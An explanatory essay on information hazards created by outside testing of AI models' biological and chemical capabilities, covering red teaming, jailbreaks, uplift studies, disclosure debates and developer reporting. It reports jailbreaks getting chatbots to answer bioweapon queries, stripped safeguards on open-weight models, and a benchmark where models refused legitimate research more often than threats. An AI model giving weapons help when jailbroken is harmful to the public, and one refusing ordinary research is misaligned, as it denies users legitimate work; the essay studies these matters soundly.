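# Information hazards from outside testing of AI models' biological and chemical capabilities

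## What information hazards are and how outside testing can create them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can explain a great deal of biology and chemistry, some of which would be useful to a person trying to make a weapon. Developers test for this before release, and so do outside testers. To learn how much a model could help an attacker, a tester has to get it to help at least partly, which leaves records that an attacker might want.

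The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues the ways knowledge can hurt people. Because potential spread counts, a document in a locked drawer can qualify. The definition covers only true information, so it excludes a chatbot's wrong answers. Bostrom leaves open how the harms weigh against the benefits, and he thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist.

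### Types of information hazard

Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the form in which the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 2013, when researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin asked a journal to publish their papers without the genetic sequence. The sequence could have made it easier for a bad actor to obtain the toxin, and the journal agreed to omit it because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin.

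An idea hazard is a general idea that can create risk even without detailed information. Bostrom's example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb, because a well-prepared group with that idea can work out the details. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to make others try it.

An attention hazard comes from pointing people to an idea or fact that is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and singling out the potent ones shortens the search. Lewis and colleagues give two historical cases in which people worried about biological weapons drew attention to them. When governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons useful and began its own programme. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one. Trying to suppress information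 can also draw attention to it. Bostrom cites Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

A template hazard arises when people copy a harmful way of doing things, as when they follow a bad role model. Such copying can also be harmless, as when a firm adopts a rival's internal organisation. A signaling hazard comes from what an action reveals, or seems to reveal, about the person who takes it. Bostrom's example is the serious academic who avoids a subject because cranks like it, which leaves an important field unstudied. In AI testing, a researcher who asks a chatbot about weapons looks to the developer much like someone who wants one. This is part of the reason for safe harbor proposals, in which developers would promise not to sue or suspend good-faith testers who follow stated rules.

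### Who the outside testers are

An outside tester is anyone who examines a model but is not employed by its developer, whether or not the developer invited them to. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists individual experts, academic groups and specialist firms as outside testers, and mentions public contests with prizes.

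Some testers work for a fee. An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to probe a chatbot before its release, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has collected troubling answers from the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Non-profit evaluators such as SecureBio build tests and run experiments, and security companies such as Cisco attack the models as they would any other software. Journalists mostly publish what testers find. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) describes a small group of expert consultants to AI companies who took their findings to the New York Times.

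Uninvited testers usually get the public version of a model. Hired testers may work with an early version that has few or no safeguards, which OpenAI sometimes provides to learn what the model can do without them.

### The three kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers, names benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies as the main ways to test a model's biological capabilities.

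A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring key, which a computer can run on one model after another. Some benchmarks measure knowledge. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts who took it. Other benchmarks measure refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) contains 107 tasks by 14 subject experts, with 61 drawn from routine research and 46 constructed as threats. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the threats, and most of the systems refused legitimate work more often than dangerous work. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but most score a single reply, while a person with bad intentions could keep asking for hours.

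Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. The tester, a person or another AI model, tries many approaches and pursues those that work. Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do, including what its safeguards normally hold back. This often requires a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Cisco's researchers tried jailbreaks on the major chatbots with questions about biological weapons. None of the models resisted fully, and the attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time, according to Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026). That rate measures how often the safeguards failed, not how good the resulting answers were.

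An uplift study measures how much better ordinary people do a task with an AI model than with a baseline such as internet search alone. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each worked under only one of these conditions. Internet-only participants had to switch off the AI summaries in their search results, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants did all the tasks on paper or on a computer. Uplift studies in a laboratory usually rely on proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, which are harmless but need the same skills as a dangerous task.

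### What a test leaves behind

A tester can finish with up to five kinds of product, and they differ a good deal in what they would give an attacker.

| Product | Main type of hazard | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of dangerous answers | Data, and template where the questioning is skilful | People with enough training to act on the answer |
| Methods for getting past safeguards | Data and template | Anyone with access to the model, until the developer fixes the weakness |
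| Test questions and answer keys | Data | Trained people stuck on a particular problem; anyone who wants to inflate a score |
| Models with safeguards removed | Data | Anyone with the hardware to run them |
| The headline result | Attention, and idea where the finding is new | People who had not thought of asking an AI model |

Transcripts draw the most concern, and their contents vary widely. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt shared some of his conversations with a reporter and judged others too dangerous to share. How hazardous a transcript is depends on whether its answers are right. Alex Sanderford, who heads trust, safety policy and enforcement at Anthropic, told the New York Times that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. He has a point, but a novice often cannot tell a correct answer from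 a confident mistake, and a specialist who tests a model and announces that a particular answer is correct supplies the check the novice lacked.

A jailbreak can be hazardous even if it contains no biology, because the same method may get a model to answer many different questions it would otherwise refuse. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that exposing a jailbreak that is not yet widely known can speed up misuse, and they call for strict access rules and responsible disclosure. The hazard shrinks once the developer fixes the weakness, but the developer cannot fix every copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

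Even a set of test questions can be hazardous. A good question about laboratory troubleshooting identifies a point where people get stuck, and the answer key gives the solution. OpenAI also uses its testers' prompts to build larger automated tests, so a few dangerous questions can grow into a dataset. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early.

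Testers sometimes remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, or train it further on specialist data, to see what a determined person could get from it. This produces a working tool that can answer questions the testers never thought to ask. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which an academic group left a large class of viruses out of its genetic model's training data as a precaution. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the open model on that kind of data.

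The headline result, such as "novices did better with a chatbot" or "no model fully resisted", contains no procedure. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reports on such tests may increase the risks that the tests examine, and asks authors not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models. Lewis and colleagues offer a way to judge how much this matters. Publicity changes little for the few sophisticated attackers, who probably know the fact already or would soon find it, but it may give the idea to many unsophisticated ones who might never have had it. The headline therefore adds most for the people furthest from being able to do harm, which is a reason to take the hazard seriously without assuming that it is large.

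### Creating a product and publishing it

Because Bostrom's definition includes potential spread, a dangerous transcript is a hazard from the moment it exists. It is stored on the tester's laptop and perhaps in the developer's logs, where someone could steal it or share it by mistake. Lewis and colleagues point out that people can generate hazardous information without any ability or wish to misuse it, and careful testers are an example.

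How much hazard a tester's transcript adds depends on the tester's access, expertise and time. If a public chatbot gives the same answer to anyone who asks plainly, the transcript adds little because the information is already easy to get. An answer that came from an early version without safeguards, or that took an expert weeks to elicit, may exist nowhere else.

Biologists have argued over both stages. In 2011 two laboratories altered a bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. The unaltered virus is often fatal in people but does not spread reliably between them. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. Some critics feared that the published sequences would make a malicious actor's work much easier. Others thought the scientists should never have done the experiments, so editing the papers would not have answered their objection.

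Creating hazardous information and publishing it call for different remedies. A tester worried about creating it can use a proxy task, or stop once the model has shown that it will answer, before collecting the full answer. Lewis and colleagues want researchers to make such decisions before the work begins, since a late, public dispute over secrecy draws attention to the information. For publication, one option is redaction, which means removing the dangerous details from a finding. Delayed disclosure means telling the developer first and the public later, after a fix or a fixed period. Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding. Bengio and colleagues also warn that researchers who carry out or publish a study of AI help with weapons may inadvertently breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

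Relman had already drawn out a chatbot's answers, at a company's request, when he spoke to the press. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* reports that he would not name the pathogen or the company, for fear of inspiring someone. Keeping the details private removed most of the data hazard, but readers still learned that a chatbot had given a scientist a plan, so the attention hazard largely remained.

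People who favour restriction argue that outside testers can produce and spread the knowledge they mean to warn about, so testers should draw out less of it and publish less of what they draw out. They add that testers can always release a withheld detail later but can't take back a published one.

Opponents of secrecy argue that it leaves developers to judge their own products, and that the public would then learn of weak safeguards only when a company chose to mention them. They say that redacting findings and delaying their publication can contain the hazard while still letting outsiders hold developers to account.

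## The case for restricting what testers draw out and publish

Much of the case for holding back comes from biosecurity, the field that tries to keep dangerous organisms and knowledge from people who would misuse them. Biosecurity researchers were arguing over risky experiments long before chatbots could answer biology questions, and Lewis and colleagues give the fullest account of the field's reasoning. They think it is a mistake to look for the right point on a scale between openness and secrecy. How open to be depends partly on who might use the information. A fact that a would-be terrorist can do nothing with may be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state.

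### Three principles for hazardous research

The first principle is to consider the hazard before the work starts. Once researchers have a result, they have strong reasons to publish it, because funders increasingly require open data and universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers. For someone testing an AI model, this would mean deciding before the first prompt which questions to ask, how far to push the model and who will keep the records.

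*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the Meselson Center at RAND, an American research organisation, turns this principle into a procedure. Project leaders assess the hazard while drafting a proposal, again within eight weeks of starting, and once more at the end. Scores for probability and impact then place the project in one of four risk categories, and in rare cases the work stops altogether. The centre acknowledges that the scheme relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short.

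Testers cannot always foresee hazards, because they learn what a model can do by questioning it. Lewis and colleagues accept that in many cases nobody could have predicted the hazard. Still, testers choose the topic and can easily write a rule in advance about when to stop. The bigger difficulty is that stopping early loses information. Once a model begins to answer, the tester knows that its safeguards failed, but only the rest of the answer shows whether the information is accurate. A tester who stops at the first line may be unable to tell the developer how serious the failure is.

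The second principle is to compare how much the information would help good actors with how much it would help bad ones, using the worst plausible scenario as a guide. For a newly discovered toxin, Lewis and colleagues imagined a new weapon of terror and leaned towards at least limited disclosure. For an altered pox virus, they imagined smallpox that could defeat the vaccine and might threaten civilisation, so they wanted a stronger case for disclosure.

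In AI testing, the question separates the parts of a finding. A regulator needs to know that a safeguard failed and how serious the model's answer was, but rarely needs the answer itself, which is mainly what an attacker wants. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), written for an introductory course, adds that software engineers can usually patch a reported weakness, while weaknesses in biological systems are often vastly harder to fix. A dangerous transcript can reveal both kinds of weakness, and the developer can fix its own safeguards but not a lack of effective medicines.

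The third principle is to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. Publishers can check who is asking for the details, as in tiered disclosure. Authors can avoid pointing out how someone might misuse a result, or write in jargon that only professionals understand. Lewis and colleagues warn that such barriers may not last as science becomes more accessible. Chatbots have since made that warning more pressing, because free ones will explain jargon to anyone.

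The principles also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. That rule can lead to bad decisions, as it did with botulinum toxin H, where withholding a genetic sequence probably slowed work on countermeasures. The same rule also implies that if uncertainty is dangerous, information that resolves it is very valuable. A well-run test of a model provides such information, so the principles support careful testing more than people who cite them to argue for silence tend to admit.

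### Easy discoveries and missing pieces

Lewis and colleagues argue that publishing even an obvious dangerous idea can add risk if the likely attackers are many amateurs, because the idea might never occur to them. Testers accused of spreading dangerous knowledge often reply that anyone could have found it, a defense that works if the likely attackers are a few experts.

This argument depends on how often an unskilled person who learns of a method can carry it out, as some invented numbers show. Suppose ten capable groups want to do harm and nine have already thought of a particular method. Publicity informs one more. Suppose there are also 10,000 amateurs, of whom one in a hundred would have thought of it unaided. Publicity that reaches all of them informs 9,900 more. If one amateur in 10,000 could carry the method out, publicity adds about one capable attacker from the amateurs, the same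 as from the capable groups. If only one in a million could, it adds almost none. The argument is stronger if AI models can coach beginners through the remaining steps.

A related worry is that defenders will come up with dangerous ideas that attackers can use. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out that biosecurity researchers are often better educated and more creative than the people they fear, and probably far more numerous. They are therefore likely to produce more dangerous ideas. An expert who spends weeks trying to draw dangerous answers out of a chatbot is doing something similar, with the chatbot's help.

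Withholding a fact can buy time even if it will come out eventually. Bakerlee and Alexanian work through an example in which one new weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and the world will learn of it in ten years if nobody discloses it. Disclosing it today means 30 years of exposure instead of 20, or 50% more. They count this as adding 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of a catastrophe, which overstates the effect. A 50% increase in something that makes up 5% of the risk raises the total by 2.5%, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would become 10.25%. That increase is much smaller, but still worth avoiding.

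They also doubt that rediscovery always comes quickly. Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, though the idea looked obvious afterwards. The comparison fits a new idea about biology better than an answer that a public chatbot gives to anyone who asks.

The last part of the argument is that many dangerous projects need several pieces of information, and one piece is less hazardous while many others remain unknown. The hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish, because it removes most of the remaining difficulty. It might be a technique with many uses, or know-how that laboratory workers learn through practice and seldom write down. By this reasoning, the textbook facts in a tester's transcript matter least, and the most worrying passages are those in which the model correctly explains why something is failing.

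A tester has to understand the whole route to a weapon to know which piece is hardest, and different attackers get stuck in different places. Publishing information may not make the difficult part any easier, either. Many biosecurity specialists were alarmed when scientists rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. But DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such work was technically challenging and would remain so after publication, which limited misuse by some kinds of attacker. Gronvall also co-wrote the Lewis paper, and the two views are compatible, because publishing the hardest piece is dangerous but a published paper often doesn't contain it.

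### Two disputes that came too late

In 2001 Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice published a paper on an altered mousepox virus. The virus killed every mouse without immunity, every vaccinated mouse and 60% of those with genetic resistance, according to *Dual-use decision making*. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and readers asked whether a similar change would let smallpox escape its vaccine.

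The serious argument about whether to publish the paper began only when it came out, too late to withdraw the information. The Australian government thought openness was safer, because another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Critics thought the paper could only endanger people. A second group at the same institution said that scientists could have predicted the result and so should never have attempted the work. That criticism weakens the case for secrecy a little, since specialists learn nothing new from a predictable result, though amateurs may. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

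Ten years later, the dispute over altered bird flu viruses began before publication, but still too late. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Newspapers soon carried his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had sent a similar one to *Nature*.

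According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, examined both papers that October. In December it unanimously recommended removing the details needed to repeat the experiments, while letting approved researchers see them. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results already submitted to a journal. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments.

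According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024), a World Health Organization workshop in February favoured full publication, and in March the board reversed itself after reading longer versions with more detail on safety precautions and benefits. A substantial minority of its members still wanted parts of Fouchier's paper removed. Both papers came out unredacted, after months of headlines reporting that a bird flu virus could become able to spread between mammals.

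Lewis and colleagues argue that trying to impose secrecy late, as in the bird flu dispute, draws attention to the work, shows attackers which approaches experts fear, and rewards scientists who want notoriety. That seems right about bird flu, but an earlier review would not necessarily have led to a better decision. The board changed its mind partly because it came to see more benefit in publishing, and knowing which mutations to look for could help scientists monitor wild viruses. Resnik reports that experts' estimates of the accident risk differed by several orders of magnitude, and meeting sooner would not have removed that disagreement. An earlier review would have avoided the publicity and let the funder refuse the experiment instead of arguing over publication.

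In 2012 the American government adopted a policy for reviewing risky life sciences research before and during the work. It covered seven categories of experiment involving listed dangerous organisms and toxins, in federally funded projects. A consultant questioning a chatbot for a private company does none of those experiments, so whether anyone considers the risks of AI testing in advance depends mostly on what the tester and the developer agree.

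### Whether public alarm has started weapons programmes

Advocates of silence often cite Japan and al-Qaeda as cases in which warnings gave an enemy the idea. The evidence for these stories is uneven, but if they are true, even a warning without technical content can do harm.

The Japanese case rests on a historical interpretation of motives. Lewis and colleagues mention it in half a sentence, drawing on W. Seth Carus's 2017 survey of a century of biological weapons programmes. The Geneva Protocol plausibly made the weapons look useful to military planners, but Japan was building up its forces and had other reasons to investigate any weapon it could get. The supposedly harmful information was a treaty banning the weapons, and hardly anyone thinks governments should have kept the ban quiet.

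The al-Qaeda case has better support, because one of the people involved described it at the time. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to an associate in 1999 that the enemy had drawn the group's attention to such weapons by "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". Bakerlee and Alexanian quote the email, while Lewis and colleagues rely on a 2002 *New Yorker* article by Lawrence Wright. The RAND working paper gives a different account, in which al-Zawahiri began a weapons programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The two accounts are compatible if the expressed concerns motivated the group and the scientific literature provided some of the method, though they disagree about when the work began. According to the RAND paper, the planned large-scale attack never happened.

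We can't tell from one man's explanation what al-Qaeda would have done without the alarm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had tried to make biological weapons in the mid-1990s, and anyone following the news could have got the idea from that. I think the email is good evidence that public worry can attract attackers' interest, but weak evidence of how often it does.

The al-Qaeda example also creates a problem for people who use it to argue for redaction. Al-Zawahiri described general talk about how easy the weapons were, so removing technical details would have changed nothing. The headlines about Relman's chatbot were the same sort of message. If the example is taken seriously, it counts most strongly against publishing the headline, which the public needs in order to judge a developer. This argument is somewhat weaker now that developers themselves write publicly about their models' biological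 risks, because each further warning tells an attacker less.

### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous findings may be published too often even if every tester is careful and wants only to do good. When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the person who takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimates its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overrated the item. Publication fits the pattern well because one person is enough to publish a finding and nobody can undo it.

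In their model, each person estimates the true value of an action with some random error. If the action is in fact harmful, each person has probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With *N* people whose errors are independent, the chance that all of them get it right is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 20 testers have all found the same dangerous answer, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 64%.

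The figure assumes that testers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they often come from the same few fields and read the same guidance. If all 20 made identical judgements, the chance would fall to 5%, the same as for one tester. A case between these two is more realistic. Suppose one dangerous finding in ten looks harmless, and each tester has a 41% chance of misjudging it but only a 1% chance of misjudging each of the other nine. The average is still 5%.

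| Number of testers | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% | 5% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make the obvious remedy, consulting other testers, less effective. Suppose 20 testers each have a 5% chance of misjudging a finding and agree to follow a majority vote. The chance that most of them are wrong is below one in a billion if their errors are independent, but it stays at 5% if they all share one blind spot. Testers who think alike should therefore also consult someone who thinks differently.

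The 5% is an assumption. In the paper's model, *p* depends on how harmful the action is compared with the typical error in people's judgement. When the two are the same size, each person has about a 16% chance of making a mistake, and among four people the chance that at least one does is about half. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. A security company that wins customers with an alarming result, or an academic who needs a paper, has a reason to judge the action favourably.

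Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can pool what they know before deciding, although with hazardous information the pooling may itself spread the hazard. They can also raise their own bar for acting. Under one set of assumptions, each of two people should act only if the benefit looks greater than about half the size of a typical error in estimating it, and each of four people only if it looks at least as large as a typical error. Or they can hand the decision to one person or institution. Even letting the tallest member decide works nearly as well in the model as more sophisticated methods, because the most optimistic member no longer decides every time. In 1974, biologists agreed to pause experiments with recombinant DNA until they could settle on guidelines, which they did at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

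So the curse is avoidable, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against treating it as a flaw of every group of agents. But testers can correct for the others only if they have some idea how many there are, and someone who finds a dangerous answer in a public chatbot usually doesn't. Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate this with an example in which 24 people discover something dangerous and keep quiet, but a 25th discloses it.

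The main objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit that much of what people now call progress came from individuals whom most of their peers would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers showing how badly the Vietnam War was going, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, goes further and argues that deference slows progress by adding to the existing pressures to conform. Its author makes an exception for areas such as sharing weapons technology, but thinks the harms there are so well known that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Testers are a fair counterexample, since they are mostly altruists whose work is to collect weapons-related answers.

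Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a more useful way to decide. He argues that institutions already limit the curse in most of life. A researcher can safely propose a drug candidate with doubtful side effects because later trials will catch them. The curse remains a problem where no later stage can catch the error. He lists rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Publishing a chatbot's dangerous answer closely fits his description, whereas publishing only the fact that a safeguard failed fits it less well, because the developer can respond and other testers can check.

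The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If publication needs the consent of five parties, and each has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless and useful report, the chance that someone blocks it is 23%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. One of the five would normally be the developer, whose product the report criticises, and its chance of objecting wrongly is surely higher than 5%. A single independent decider would avoid both problems, provided that the testers and the developer trusted it.

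### Hazard without publication

Some people want to restrict elicitation as well as publication, because a record can leak even if its owner never publishes it. Bakerlee and Alexanian generally discourage even small, trusted groups from brainstorming new biological threats, since it is very hard to know whom to trust. They mention Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher whom the FBI named as its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people. Ivins died before he could stand trial. More commonly, secrets get out through carelessness. Bakerlee and Alexanian link to a report of American soldiers who exposed nuclear weapons secrets by putting them into flashcard apps. Even physical samples get lost, and files are easier to lose track of. Resnik describes six vials of smallpox virus that turned up in 2014 during an inventory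 of a cold storage room at the National Institutes of Health.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold a dangerous transcript, much as in the unilateralist's curse. If 20 people each hold a copy, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of theft or accidental release, the chance that at least one gets out within five years is about 63%. A leak of a model with its safeguards removed would be worse. Records may also grow more dangerous with age. Crawford and colleagues note that publishing the smallpox genome posed little danger at the time, when nobody could build a virus from a sequence, and that cheaper DNA synthesis later changed this.

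I think the leak argument is sound, but it applies to developers as much as to outsiders. A developer keeps its own test results and versions of its models without safeguards, so excluding outside testers would still leave a large store of hazardous material that could leak. The argument supports keeping fewer copies, deleting them sooner and using proxy tasks where they are adequate. It would support excluding outsiders only if they protected such material less well than developers do, or added so many copies that the total risk rose sharply.

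Bakerlee and Alexanian do not extend their warnings to most AI testing. As of March 2024, they considered the published red teaming of AI models fairly responsible, partly because it could lead developers or policymakers to improve security, and because it had focused on whether models made known weapons easier to obtain, not on finding new ones. Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgment is out of date, but the reasons behind it still give testers a workable limit. They can examine known dangers where a finding could lead to a fix, and avoid asking a model to invent a weapon. Someone still has to check whether a model could invent one, and if only the developer is allowed to, outsiders have to trust its results.

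## The case that secrecy shields developers

Developers hold the fullest records of what their models can do and decide how much of those records others see. Most critics of secrecy accept that some answers about weapons should stay private, but they object to leaving that decision to the company that a bad result would embarrass.

### The conflict of interest

A finding of dangerous capabilities can delay a release or force a developer to add safeguards that annoy paying customers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares AI developers with social media companies, which have often blocked researchers from studying their platforms. Keeping researchers out protects a company from bad headlines and lawsuits, but the public knows less as a result. Calling a finding an information hazard has the same effect, and outsiders can hardly dispute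 the label without seeing the finding.

The hazard label can lose much of its meaning if developers also use it to hide embarrassing findings. Suppose testers produce 100 findings about a model. Twenty contain details that would help an attacker and 50 would embarrass the developer, including 10 that do both. A disinterested reviewer would withhold only the 20 dangerous findings, but a developer that also withheld the embarrassing ones would hold back 60. Outsiders would see 60 findings marked as hazardous and could not tell which 20 were.

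Secrecy can shield developers without anyone lying. An employee who is unsure whether a detail is dangerous can cite the biosecurity principle of being cautious when uncertain, and that caution also suits the employer. The Frontier Model Forum has a sound security reason for asking authors not to draw attention to especially vulnerable models, but the request also protects the forum's member developers.

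Developers sometimes volunteer bad news. Anthropic put stricter protections on its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make weapons. A company may also gain from looking careful or from having a model that sounds powerful. Outside testers have their own motives. For example, a security firm may sell protection against the flaws it announces. Developers' conflict of interest is a good reason for outside checks, but it doesn't show that a particular developer is hiding anything.

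### Rules that discourage outside testers

Developers' terms of service forbid much of what outside testers do. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and found that the terms of popular systems prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. Companies write these rules to stop malicious users, but the rules also apply to well-meaning testers. Testers who break them can lose their accounts or be sued, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

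Several companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as those that give access to other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, even if the researcher's findings had embarrassed them.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. They kept most of the details private to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check those cases. The one case they describe doesn't involve weapons. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning.

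The paper also describes research that people delayed, narrowed or never started. Many researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting their own work. The uncertainty gave them a reason to study milder attacks instead of the most dangerous ones. Some shared their results only with close contacts, because nobody had told them what they could safely publish. Getting into a company's own research programme seemed to depend partly on knowing someone who worked at the company.

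All of this comes from informal conversations between the authors and colleagues who test models. The authors call the sample imperfect because it leaves out anyone the rules had scared off completely, which would make the deterrent look weaker than it is. But they were also campaigning to change the rules, and they don't count the suspensions or abandoned projects. The conversations are good evidence that the rules deter some testers, but poor evidence of how many. They also provide little evidence about biology, where a company has stronger reasons to close a suspicious account.

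Strict rules on testing models that companies can repair could make the hazard worse, because they push some testers towards open-weight models, where a jailbreak may keep working indefinitely. Many testers preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers without risking an account.

OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, although the authors found the new scope ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking other developers for similar protection. Almost a year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, by several of the same authors, reported that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. Many of these companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that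 they would encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses.

Invited testers don't risk losing their accounts, but they have to agree on terms with the developer. In 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research reviewed an internal OpenAI system. OpenAI received the full report, the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

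### What developers' own reports leave out

The public therefore relies heavily on the reports that developers publish alongside new models. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined what eight developers had disclosed about their biological testing. Ho and Berg found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for help with weapons, but the only detail it gave was that the work included red teaming. The other three described their tests, and Ho and Berg counted how many were benchmarks with closed questions.

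| Report | Benchmarks | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 4 of 10 (40%) | Three uplift or red teaming exercises, two tests marked by hand, one of unclear format |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 2 of 4 (50%) | Two open-ended tests, one marked by computer and one by hand |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 5 (80%) | One open-ended test marked by hand |

Benchmarks were the only tests whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because they could usually see example questions. But models were close to full marks on most public benchmarks, so those were no longer informative. A low score would have been reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether a beginner could do the work in a laboratory. Uplift trials and red teaming more closely resemble a real attempt, but developers said much less about how they ran them.

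Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, which tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon, shows the difficulty. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic expressed the gain from using the model as a multiple of that score. Its threshold for significant extra risk was five times the internet-only score, or 125%. Either participants could score more than 100% or nobody could reach the threshold, and the report didn't give the maximum score. It also mentioned a "raw uplift" of 0.8 without explaining how that related to the multiple. The 0.8 matches the fivefold threshold if raw uplift means the gain divided by the score with the model's help, since (125 − 25) ÷ 125 = 0.8, but Ho and Berg had to guess at that definition.

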